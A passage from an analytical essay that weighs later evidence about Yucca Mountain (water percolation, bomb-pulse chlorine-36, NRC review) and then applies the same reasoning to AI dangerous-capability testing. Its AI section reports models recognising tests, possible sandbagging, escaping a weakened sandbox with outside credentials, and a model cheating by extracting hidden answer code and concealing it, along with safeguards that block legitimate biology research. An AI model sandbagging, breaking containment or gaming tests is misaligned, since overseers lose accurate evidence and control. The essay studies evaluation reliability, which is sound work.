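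## Did later evidence from the mountain bear the critics out?

Nobody can yet check a forecast about the next 10,000 years, but within a decade or so scientists had better answers to some questions that the DOE's experts had answered by judgment. Between September 1994 and April 1997, a boring machine cut a tunnel about eight kilometers long through the mountain, down to the level planned for the waste. Scientists could then directly sample rock they had previously reached only through boreholes.

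Such evidence is a better test of the experts' reasoning than of the site's safety. If a new measurement falls far outside the range the experts had considered plausible, they were probably too confident. The site may still be safe, because bad reasoning can lead to a true conclusion. A revised figure counts against the site only if the case for safety depended on the old one.

### How much water moves through the mountain

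The most important revision concerned percolation, the amount of water that moves down through the rock each year. Hydrologists express it as the depth of the layer that water would form. In *Unsaturated flow modeling in performance assessments for the Yucca Mountain disposal system*, Rechard, Birkholzer and colleagues (2013) trace the DOE's estimates from 1984 on and report that uncertainty about percolation usually contributed much to the uncertainty about how well the repository would perform.

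In 1983 scientists at the U.S. Geological Survey saw enough fractures in exposed rock to expect that any water that got past the soil would reach the repository. They estimated 4.5 to 6 millimeters a year, a little above the early estimates that Macfarlane lists. In 1984 the Survey proposed instead that most of the water would turn sideways at the base of a layer of softer tuff above the repository, so that only half a millimeter a year would get through. The DOE used the newer idea in the calculations behind its environmental assessment and kept roughly the older figure only for a wetter future climate.

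After work in more than 60 deep boreholes and two large tunnels, Bodvarsson's *Water Flow in the Unsaturated Zone at Yucca Mountain* (2003) estimated that water flow in the present climate averages about 5 millimeters a year, close to the Survey's first estimate. Daniel Metlay's history of these estimates, *From Tin Roof to Torn Wet Blanket* (2000), is named for two pictures of the mountain, first as a tin roof that sheds nearly all the rain and later as a torn wet blanket that holds some of the water and lets the rest run through the holes.

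| Estimate | Percolation at repository depth, in millimeters a year | Reason for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Geological Survey, 1983 | 4.5 to 6 | Fractures carry the water straight down |
| DOE's environmental assessment, 1984–1986 | 0.1 to 0.5 | Solid rock conducts little water, and the softer layer diverts most of it |
| DOE's performance assessment, 1991 | 1 on average, with a spread | The softer layer diverts most of the water |
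| Bodvarsson, 2003 | About 5 on average | Data from boreholes and tunnels |

The 1991 assessment put the repository's area at 5.6 square kilometers. Over that area, half a millimeter of water a year is about 2,800 cubic meters, and 5 millimeters is about 28,000.

The DOE based its argument for the low figure on measurements showing that the pores in the rock were only 50 to 70 percent full of water. Computer simulations could reproduce this only if percolation was half a millimeter a year or less. The DOE reasoned that if much water were moving through the mountain, the pores would be nearly full, so not much water was moving. This argument is logically valid, but its first premise was doubtful. Pores draw in water, so the premise holds if water in a fracture soaks into the rock before it gets far. But if the water runs down the fracture too fast to soak in, the pores can stay partly empty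 however much flows past.

One of the DOE's main models assumed that water in the fractures and water in the pores were always at the same pressure, so it in effect assumed that water soaked from the fractures into the pores. More measurements of the pores would not have revealed the mistake. The later evidence therefore supports Shrader-Frechette's complaint about untested groundwater models.

The DOE's analysts had begun to doubt the model before she published. Their 1991 assessment included a second model, in which water ran only through fractures, because Rechard and colleagues say that enough circumstantial evidence for such flow had accumulated by then. But the analysts still took the amount of water from the Survey's 1984 proposal. They set the average at 1 millimeter a year and, not knowing how uncertain that was, spread the possibilities around it with an exponential distribution.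 This gives

chance that percolation exceeds x = e^(−x/m)

where m is the average. With m equal to 1, the chance of more than 5 millimeters is e^(−5), or about 0.7 percent. The analysts thought this spread wide enough to cover both the present climate and a wetter one, yet Bodvarsson's figure for the present climate alone falls in the last 1 percent.

Mathematicians favor the exponential distribution when they know only the average of a positive quantity, because it adds the fewest further assumptions. But the analysts did not know the average. If they had given equal weight to averages of 1 and 5 millimeters, roughly the Survey's two proposals, the chance of more than 5 millimeters would have been about 19 percent. This is one missed estimate, and Bodvarsson's figure is also an estimate, so it is weaker evidence than the seven misses in the reactor study. Still, it clearly shows how a precise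 distribution can hide a disagreement among experts.

The error weakened the DOE's confidence more than its conclusion. The DOE had also run the early calculations at 20 millimeters a year, the basis for its claim that releases would stay within the limits at forty times its upper estimate. Five millimeters a year is well below that rate. Another simplification in the same calculations made the site look worse than it was. The DOE assumed that as much as a quarter of the percolating water could enter the repository's openings, because mining would remove about a quarter of the rock. In rock that is not saturated, most of the water flows around an opening instead of dripping into it.

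### Fallout at repository depth

A safety margin for the amount of water protects less against a mistake about how fast it moves. Nuclear tests over the Pacific in the 1950s and early 1960s produced large amounts of chlorine-36, a radioactive form of chlorine, which fell to earth around the world. If rock contains clearly more chlorine-36 than occurs naturally, water must have reached it since the tests began.

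Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory looked for this fallout, known as bomb-pulse chlorine-36, in salts washed from rock from the new tunnel. In 1996, the Las Vegas Sun's *tainted rocks found* reported their draft finding that, among 52 samples, the isotope clustered at five places along the first 3,400 meters. *Chlorine-36 Validation Study at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (Paces and Roback, 2006) reports that the laboratory eventually found it in 37 of 288 samples, or 13 percent. Rain over the past 10,000 years has carried about 500 atoms of chlorine-36 for every million billion atoms of chlorine, and ice-age rain carried up to about 1,100. The scientists counted a sample as containing fallout only if it was above 1,250.

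The finding meant that some water had traveled 200 to 300 meters down in about 50 years. Even the higher estimate of percolation cannot explain this if the water moves evenly through the rock. Suppose, for illustration, that water fills 6 percent of the rock's volume. At 5 millimeters a year, it advances

5 / 0.06 ≈ 83 millimeters a year

and takes about 3,600 years to go down 300 meters. At half a millimeter a year, it would take 36,000 years. To arrive within 50 years it has to cover at least 6 meters a year, about 70 times as fast as the first figure, so it must have come down through cracks. Campbell, Wolfsberg and colleagues (2003), in *Chlorine-36 data at Yucca Mountain*, tested this statistically and found general support for the view that water gets down so quickly only where a fault cuts through the softer layer. Away from such faults, the layer does slow the water.

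Paces and Roback describe the amounts of fast water as small, and Bodvarsson says that only a very small fraction of the mountain's fractures carry any. The 13 percent does not measure how much of the whole mountain has fast flow, because about a third of the Los Alamos samples came from faults and similar features that the scientists had deliberately sought out. The water was still within the site, some 240 meters above the water table, and from the water table it would have to travel kilometers sideways to reach the outside environment. The fallout showed that the ESSE team had been right to worry about fast paths it had not found, but it did not show that the site failed the rule about groundwater travel time, because that rule concerns the whole journey.

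### The attempt to repeat the finding

The DOE asked the Geological Survey to check the Los Alamos result. There was some reason to suspect contamination, because years before, rock cuttings from a borehole at the site had contained up to 27,040 atoms of chlorine-36 per million billion atoms of chlorine, more than fallout could explain. The drillers had used the same equipment near an old test site for nuclear rockets, where the soil contained up to 227,102. Solid core from the borehole gave lower readings, from 1,152 to 7,937, which the Los Alamos scientists still took as a clear sign of fallout.

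The Survey took core from 50 new boreholes in two parts of the tunnel where Los Alamos had found many high readings, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analyzed samples from it. The first attempt could hardly have found fallout, because the laboratory shook the samples in water so vigorously that it pulverized them and released old chlorine from inside the rock. That chlorine has a chlorine-36 reading of only about 50 on the same scale. If one part of chlorine at 2,000 mixes with nine parts at 50, the mixture reads 245, and the fallout can no longer be detected. The study's participants then agreed on a gentler method, soaking the rock for an hour.

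| Samples | Who prepared them | Chlorine-36 atoms per million billion chlorine atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 34 cores from the new boreholes | Geological Survey | 137 to 615 |
| 6 cores from a side tunnel near a fault | Geological Survey | 226 to 717 |
| 7 cores from the same side tunnel | Los Alamos | 1,016 to 8,558 |

The Survey's samples showed no fallout, while the new Los Alamos samples agreed with the old ones. Chance is a poor explanation for the difference, because if each of the 34 new cores independently had a 13 percent chance of showing fallout, the chance that none would is about 0.9 percent. The measuring instrument is also a poor explanation, because Livermore measured all three sets. The difference seems to have arisen earlier, in the choice of rock or in its preparation. Los Alamos may have contaminated its samples, which would make its result a false alarm, or the Survey's samples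 or method may have missed fallout that was there, which would mean its search had a low detection probability. Paces and Roback could not tell which had happened.

A second tracer, tritium, provides some further evidence. Nuclear tests released it too, and scientists had traced it at Maxey Flats. The Survey and Los Alamos disagreed about how much tritium proves that water is modern, but by either standard, water from several faulted parts of the tunnel had entered the mountain after 1952. However, the locations of the two tracers did not fully match, because tritium was widespread at the tunnel's southern end, where Los Alamos had found no fallout chlorine.

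*Recent measurements of 36Cl in Yucca Mountain rock, soil and seepage*, a later study with new samples, reports a ratio that suggests bomb-pulse chlorine at one fault in the tunnel and none at four other places. Overall, the evidence favors fast flow along at least a few faults, but how many is unclear. Macfarlane writes that academic hydrologists were satisfied with the original finding, but she quotes the scientists who made it, and they were not neutral. It is a mistake to cite the 1996 results as settled proof against the site, or the Survey's clean samples as proof for it.

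### From the rock to the containers

While the dispute continued, the DOE changed its models to include fast paths and came to rely much more on metal barriers. In the 1980s it had planned to use small, thin-walled stainless steel containers in dry rock. NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report Related to Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes* describes the later design, in which the containers had an outer wall of Alloy 22, a corrosion-resistant nickel alloy, and sat beneath metal drip shields that would keep water from falling on them.

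Macfarlane cites DOE results that credited the containers with more than 99 percent of the site's ability to isolate the waste for 10,000 years, and the geology with 0.1 percent. These percentages understate what the rock can do, because little waste reaches it while the containers are intact. A more informative DOE calculation left the containers out of the model. It found that people near the site would receive a dose of 500 millirem at 2,000 years after closure, over 30 times the EPA's later limit of 15 millirem a year. With the containers included, doses peaked at 800 millirem a year, but only after 200,000 years.

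According to the DOE's own later model, then, the rock alone could not have met that limit. This weakens the earlier claim that the mountain's dryness would do the most to contain the waste. It does not quite refute the 1986 assessment, which used a limit on the total quantity released rather than on dose. But the case for the site's safety now had to rest more on evidence about corrosion than on hydrology, and the corrosion tests were also short.

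Another early assumption failed in a similar way. Scientists had expected any plutonium that escaped to stay near the waste because it barely dissolves in water. Research in the 1990s showed that plutonium can also attach to colloids, particles so small that they move with the water almost as if they were dissolved, and that it had traveled long distances this way at the neighboring Nevada Test Site. The expectation had been reasonable for dissolved plutonium, but it left out transport by colloids, which nobody had looked for. As of 2003, according to Macfarlane, nobody had yet collected data on how much colloids would matter at Yucca Mountain itself.

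While the DOE was changing the design, it and the NRC also replaced their separate tests of the rock with a single calculation for the whole repository. Nevada sued, contending that the DOE had changed its guidelines to suit the data. The DOE answered that separate disqualifying conditions would "mask how the system as an integrated whole would function". Judging the whole system is sensible engineering, since a strong container can make up for wet rock. But passing a test that was rewritten after the results came in is weaker evidence for a site than passing one set in advance.

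### The water that did not rise

In another dispute about water, the later evidence favored the DOE. In the late 1980s Jerry Szymanski, a DOE geologist, argued that earthquakes had repeatedly driven groundwater up through the mountain, to the level of the planned repository and higher. If that happened again, the water could flood the waste. He pointed to veins of calcite and opal in faults near the surface, which he thought rising water had left behind.

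In outline, this argument affirms the consequent. Rising groundwater would leave veins, and there are veins, but rainwater seeping down through the soil can leave them too. The National Academy of Sciences panel that estimated how far a wetter climate might raise the water table also concluded in 1992 that rainwater better explained the veins, and it found no good evidence that groundwater had risen as Szymanski claimed.

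Geologists were later able to test the two explanations against each other in the tunnel. Minerals there tend to lie on the floors of cavities, as they would if water had trickled in from above. Water that filled a cavity from below should have coated the walls and ceiling as well. Some calcite contained tiny pockets of fluid that had been warm when the crystals trapped it, which supporters of Szymanski's idea took as a sign of hot water from the depths. Geologists at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, then dated the crystals and found that the warm fluid was millions of years old.

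The DOE's side had a sound argument from the absence of deposits here. A flood of mineral-rich water should leave lasting deposits, geologists had looked for them in the right places, and the record they searched was far longer than 10,000 years. Such cases get less attention than the revised percolation figures, so a list of the project's well-known mistakes makes its scientists seem right less often than they were.

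### What the license reviewers found

The ESSE team had expected "no unusual impediments" to acquiring the land for the repository. The DOE applied for a license in 2008. In volume four of its review of the application, published in December 2014, the NRC staff found that the DOE had neither acquired the land nor obtained a permanent reservation of it. A bill to reserve the land had gone to Congress in 2007 but had not become law. Earlier temporary reservations had expired, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *NRC finds hole in Yucca Mountain bid*.

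The DOE had no water rights either. In July 1997 it asked Nevada for permanent rights to 430 acre-feet a year, about 530,000 cubic meters, from five wells, to build and run the repository. Nevada's state engineer refused, and the federal government's appeals had not succeeded by the time of the review.

Both the refusal and the failed bill came before the Obama administration decided to abandon the site, so that decision doesn't explain all of this. Congress could still have supplied the land, just as it had overridden Nevada in 2002. The ESSE team was therefore right that a legal process existed, but it was wrong to treat the process as a sign that nothing would stand in the way, because the state's opposition was already well known.

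According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, its staff found "with reasonable assurance" that the DOE's application met the applicable regulations except those on land and water rights. The regulations it met included the safety rules for the period after the repository closes, which had been the main subject of the dispute. Exchange Monitor's *Citing Water/Land Ownership Issues, Staff Recommends Against Construction Authorization* (2015) notes that the finding was subject to conditions the staff proposed for any permit. One would have required the DOE to report the results of any research needed to resolve a new safety question. The staff advised against authorizing construction for the time being. Its reasons, as Power Magazine (2015) reports, were the missing land and water rights and an unfinished supplement to the environmental impact statement, rather than any finding that waste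 would escape.

The NRC staff's finding is the best evidence that the DOE's conclusion may have been right, since the reviewers did not work for the department and had far more data than the ESSE team. It is weaker evidence that the earlier argument from dry rock was sound, because the staff judged a repository with drip shields and Alloy 22 containers, under rules written later. The finding also did not go through a full hearing, because the NRC's licensing board had suspended the case in September 2011. The Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, another independent body, had earlier expressed only "limited confidence" in the DOE's performance estimates and, according to Stover, attributed this to "gaps in data and basic understanding".

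The license rules required the DOE to keep testing its assumptions during construction and operation, and to keep the waste retrievable in the meantime. The plan included monitoring water that seeped into the tunnels, corroding samples of the container metal, and heating one tunnel ahead of the rest to see how the rock and the containers responded. This was closer to Shrader-Frechette's monitored storage than either side's rhetoric would suggest, although the waste would already have been in the place intended for its permanent disposal. The DOE closed its nuclear waste office in September 2010. The repository was never built, so the work planned for its tunnels never began.

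## Do AI developers infer safety from tests that find no danger?

The DOE's judgment of Yucca Mountain never put anyone at risk, but AI developers act on such judgments several times a year. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but organizations have to apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions on biology and computer security.

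Before releasing a model, the developer tests it for dangerous abilities and reports the results in a system card. The developer compares the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could take the place of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. When a model does badly on the tests for a threshold, the developer has to decide whether that shows the model is below it.

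### From a failed test to a claim of inability

To judge whether a model would help a terrorist make a weapon, testers give it other tasks and argue from its failures, since they cannot let a terrorist try. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) call this an inability argument in *Safety Cases*. It is one kind of safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies the method to AI.

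An inability argument concludes that a model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. Its usual steps are roughly these:

1. A red team, meaning testers who play the attacker, works out how someone could use the model to cause serious harm.
2. The red team designs proxy tasks, which a model would have to manage in order to carry out any of those plans.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning, which is further training on how to do them.
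4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability to do such tasks if the model has it.
5. The model will not gain the ability while it is in use.
6. The red team is about as good as real attackers at thinking of plans.

Only step 3 reports the result of a test. Step 4 is a claim about how likely the test was to detect a danger if one existed. The DOE's findings usually included no such claim, so an inability argument written out in full is better than the argument Shrader-Frechette attacked. Step 6 covers dangers that nobody on the red team has thought of, like the flaking glass at Argonne. Clymer and colleagues admit that step 6 could be hard to justify, because no red team is likely to think of everything.

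*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to cyberattacks. In one scenario, a model helps a technical person without security training find weaknesses in the software that runs a country's critical infrastructure. The proxy tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. If a cybersecurity apprentice working without the model scores higher than the untrained person does with it, the developer concludes that the model does not make untrained people as dangerous as apprentices.

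That conclusion requires the exercises to resemble real attacks, the apprentice's score to be accurate, and the testers to have brought out the model's full ability. Goemans and colleagues list "defeaters" for such claims, or ways they could turn out false. For instance, testers under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly. Some claims in the template also remain assumptions without evidence, including the claim that it covers all the main reasons a test might underestimate a model.

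Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest dangerous scenarios, because a model that cannot help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a sophisticated one. This is sensible if models gain abilities in a fixed order, as people roughly do, but the inference would fail for a model that could do some hard tasks while failing easier ones.

The template treats each claim as simply true or false, which its authors count as a weakness. They suggest giving each claim a probability and working out what follows for the whole argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* likewise lists the assessment of confidence among the standard features of safety cases in other industries. The arithmetic is sobering. If a developer is 95 percent sure of each of the six steps, and the steps are independent, the chance that all six hold is

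0.95^6 ≈ 0.74

To be 95 percent sure of all six steps, the developer would have to be more than 99 percent sure of each. If a step fails, the model may still be harmless, but the argument no longer supports that conclusion.

### How hard the testers tried

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out everything a model can do. When elicitation is poor, tests are likely to miss dangerous capabilities, so a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks them. Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (AI Lab Watch, 2025) collects several examples.

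Meta reported tests of whether one of its models had dangerous hacking abilities. Other researchers repeated some of them using better methods to elicit the model's abilities, and on one set of tasks the score rose from 5 percent to 100 percent. Stein-Perlman did not think the model was dangerous, but he objected that Meta had relied on tests that could not have shown whether it was. Like the DOE's low estimate of percolation, Meta's scores were a bad reason for a conclusion that may have been correct.

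On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored its model Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and the newer Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24. METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, had already scored Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51. The two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's score was lower because it had done less to draw out the model's abilities, though he allowed that there might be a good reason for the difference.

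The number of attempts also matters. Google DeepMind first gave its model one attempt at each AI research task and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. If a model can do a dangerous task one time in ten, a single attempt will miss the ability 90 percent of the time, but ten independent attempts will all fail only about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10). Someone who wants to misuse the model can usually keep trying, so a test with one attempt can understate the danger.

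Developers can allow for weak elicitation by setting the threshold low enough that a model scoring below it would still be harmless if it did much better in the world than in the test. Goemans and colleagues recommend this, partly because a government might fine-tune a model on secret data that testers do not have. The DOE did something similar when it checked its calculations at forty times its upper estimate of the water flow. But the margin has to be wide enough to cover the gains from better elicitation methods, which raised scores by factors of about 2.4, 5 and 20 in Stein-Perlman's examples.

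A high score does not have this weakness, because it shows that the model can do the task tested. The score may still exaggerate the danger if that task is easier than the real-world one.

### When the model recognizes the test

An AI model may behave differently when something in its situation indicates that it is being tested, whereas the water in Yucca Mountain did not move more slowly because hydrologists were measuring it. The ability to recognize a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, can lower the probability that a test detects a danger in two ways. In a test of behavior, the model may behave better than it otherwise would. In a test of ability, it may do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

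Anthropic measures evaluation awareness partly with tools that read a model's internal activity. An AI judge scores each test transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43 percent of the transcripts from Mythos 5.2's behavioral audit scored 6 or more, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about in which direction or by how much the awareness changed the model's behavior. Without that information, nobody can work out how much evidence of safety a clean audit provides.

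An invented example shows how much test recognition could matter. Suppose a test detects a harmful tendency 95 percent of the time when the model believes the situation is real, and never when the model recognizes the test. If the model recognizes 43 percent of tests, a single test has a 0.57 × 0.95, or about 0.54, probability of detecting the tendency. Starting from an even chance that the tendency exists, a clean result lowers that chance to 31 percent, compared with 5 percent if the model never recognized tests. The 31 percent is probably too high, because many of the choices behind the 43 percent figure may have nothing to do with hiding harm. An audit also contains many transcripts. If recognition is random, more testing will help, because the model will probably fail to recognize some of the tests that matter. More testing won't help if the model always recognizes the tests that matter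 most.

One of Anthropic's test results could reflect either good behavior or the model's ability to recognize a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes how Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. The model could complete most of the tasks only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested.

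The results for Opus 5.5 help separate the two explanations. It broke out in 3.3 percent of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent, although their awareness scores in the audits were almost the same. So evaluation awareness, at least as Anthropic measures it, does not seem to explain most of the improvement. This is not conclusive, because the awareness scores and breakout rates come from different tests.

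Anthropic accepts that when its models suspect they are being tested, their behavior in real use is harder to predict. It says it supplements its tests by monitoring models during training, reviewing transcripts of their use inside the company, bringing in outside testers, and studying the models' internal workings. The transcripts probably help most, because a model has less reason to suspect a test during ordinary work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

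The same report claims that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to do harmful things without being caught. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, doubts that current tests can support such claims. It argues that the models probably recognize the tests and could plausibly fail them on purpose, and that testers may not have brought out the models' full ability.

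Sandbagging is harder to establish. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reports separate biology tests for the two upper thresholds in the company's safety policy, High and the more serious Critical. Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and did slightly worse on the tests for High. Of two outside groups, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found both gains and losses. Two experts thought the model was weak at thinking up threats. Mowshowitz's best guess is that the model recognized the tests and deliberately underperformed.

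That would account for the pattern, but so would ordinary differences between tests, which measure different skills and have their own errors. The scores alone cannot show which explanation is right. Goemans and colleagues suggest fine-tuning as a check, because a model that is hiding an ability should struggle to keep failing after it is trained on successful examples. Fine-tuning may still miss a hidden ability if the examples are poor.

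### A trial with 153 novices

Most biology tests for AI models consist of written questions, but the danger lies in what people could do in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, and they involved a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. The study randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Neither group received instructions, and both had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones.

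Hong and colleagues had announced in advance that their main result would be the number of people who completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant.

This result does not prove that the models were no help. "No significant difference" means only that chance could easily have produced the observed difference even if the models had no effect. Chance could also have hidden a real benefit, especially in a trial with nine successes. Before the trial, the researchers assumed that about 19 percent of people without AI models would succeed, and 40 percent of those with them.

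Unusually, Hong and colleagues also worked out how likely their trial was to find a benefit of a given size. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of showing it. If they had tripled the odds, to a success rate of about 17 percent, the chance was 73 percent. These are detection probabilities, the numbers that the Yucca Mountain studies almost never supplied. With the usual false-alarm rate of 5 percent, a result that is not significant multiplies the odds of a benefit by (1 − d) / 0.95:

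| Suppose the models either did nothing or | Detection probability | Chance of the benefit before the trial | Chance after a result that is not significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled the odds of success | 0.36 | 50% | 40% |
| Tripled the odds of success | 0.73 | 50% | 22% |

Someone who gave a 50% chance that the models doubled the odds should lower that estimate only slightly afterwards. The actual counts provide a little more evidence against a large benefit than the table does, because they were slightly unfavorable to the models.

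Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI models multiplied the rate of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which means no effect, but they estimated about an 86 percent probability of some benefit. People with AI models were also more likely to complete 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of people with AI models succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without. The researchers chose the combined analysis only after the trial, so it deserves less trust than the main result, but it suggests a modest benefit.

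The upper end of the interval is more useful for a release decision than the phrase "no significant difference", because it implies that a tenfold benefit is very unlikely, at least for those models and those people. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI models, and 40 percent of those with access never uploaded an image. They also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The result also does not apply directly to a model released in late 2026, since the trial ended in August 2025.

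The trial also partly supports the developers, because models that beat experts on written biology tests gave novices at most modest help in the laboratory. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. So although weak elicitation hides danger, strong scores on written tests may exaggerate it.

### What developers do when they cannot tell

When the evidence about Yucca Mountain was missing or mixed, the ESSE team's rules gave the site a lower-level finding that it was suitable. AI developers sometimes do the opposite. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote of the three GPT-5.6 models that it was "treating Sol, Terra and Luna as High capability" in biology and cybersecurity. A model treated as High gets the safeguards for that level, even without proof that it has the ability. Anthropic took a similar approach with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According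 to AI Lab Watch, the company said that this model might have dangerous biological abilities, which was enough to call for strong safeguards, and that the weaker Sonnet 4 stayed below the level that required them.

| What the tests showed | ESSE's rule | Safeguards unless the danger is ruled out | Rule with a third verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is there | Unsuitable | Safeguards | Dangerous |
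| Too little to tell | Suitable, lower level | Safeguards | Unknown |
| They found no danger, and probably would have | Suitable | No extra safeguards | Safe enough |

Whether the cautious rule is worth its cost depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let p be the chance that a model has the dangerous ability, h the harm to expect if such a model goes out unprotected, and c the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent all of the harm, they are worth having when

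p × h > c, or p > c / h

If the harm from a dangerous model would be a thousand times the cost of safeguards, the safeguards are worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above 0.1 percent. Few tests can justify an estimate that low. Someone who starts with an estimate of 10 percent, then finds nothing in a search that had a 95 percent chance of detecting any danger present, would still have an estimate of about 0.6 percent.

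However, safeguards can block legitimate work. Help Net Security reports that Fable's safeguards block most biology research tasks, and Anthropic said in the Fable 5.1 card that it expected its cybersecurity safeguards to block some harmless requests. Safeguards also don't prevent all harm, and other people can remove them from an open-weight model, which anyone can copy and modify.

Developers do not apply the cautious rule to every threshold. OpenAI said the GPT-5.6 models did not reach High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Despite this uncertainty, Anthropic did not treat the model as though it had reached CB-2, and it released Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as the previous version.

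Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same verdict on Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says that it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and "did not improve on several of the weaknesses we considered disqualifying for CB-2". This is better than an appeal to ignorance, because the testers had seen the model fail in ways that matter for the threshold. But the verdict depends on the earlier one, so the uncertainty about Mythos 5.1 carries over. It also assumes that nobody else could get the model past those weaknesses with better elicitation.

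Once a developer accepts that a model has crossed a threshold, it needs a safety argument that doesn't rely on the model being unable to cause serious harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on this inability, and that the argument would stop working as models improved. That has begun to happen. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and High for biology. OpenAI still released it, with safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, citing a "large increase in capabilities", and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive work.

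Developers also argue from absence when they have to show that their safeguards work. A jailbreak is a way to get a model past its safeguards, and Anthropic wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. This claim has the same form as the DOE's finding on tectonics, and it is good evidence only if skilled people tried hard to break the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues point out that testers may put less effort into finding jailbreaks than all of a model's users combined. To address this problem, Anthropic left a wider safety margin by blocking some borderline requests that would probably have done no harm.

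### Three numbers and no measurement

Shrader-Frechette wanted assessors to be able to say that their data were inadequate. METR (2026) did so in June, after testing GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated in these tests more often than any public model METR had measured with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

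| How METR counted attempts with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The middle interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. METR wrote that "we do not consider any of these numbers to represent a robust measurement".

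METR still judged that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based on other test scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was reasonable, since one failed measurement does not invalidate other evidence. But OpenAI had supplied the other scores, and its communications and legal staff had to approve the post before METR could publish it. METR said that it had not changed its conclusions because of this review, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

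OpenAI caught its model Sol cheating and concealing what it had done, and told METR. This somewhat reassured METR, which took it as a sign that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. METR said it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

Finding small faults can be more reassuring than finding none, because it shows that the search is able to detect faults. A search that has never found anything may have a detection probability of zero. The reassurance is limited, because much of the misbehavior that OpenAI and METR saw was fairly open, and a test that catches careless cheating may miss careful cheating. Developers can check how well their tests detect hidden misbehavior in a way that the DOE's geologists could not. They can train a model to misbehave in secret, give it to testers who do not know what they are looking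 for, and count how often the testers discover the misbehavior.

### What would change their minds?

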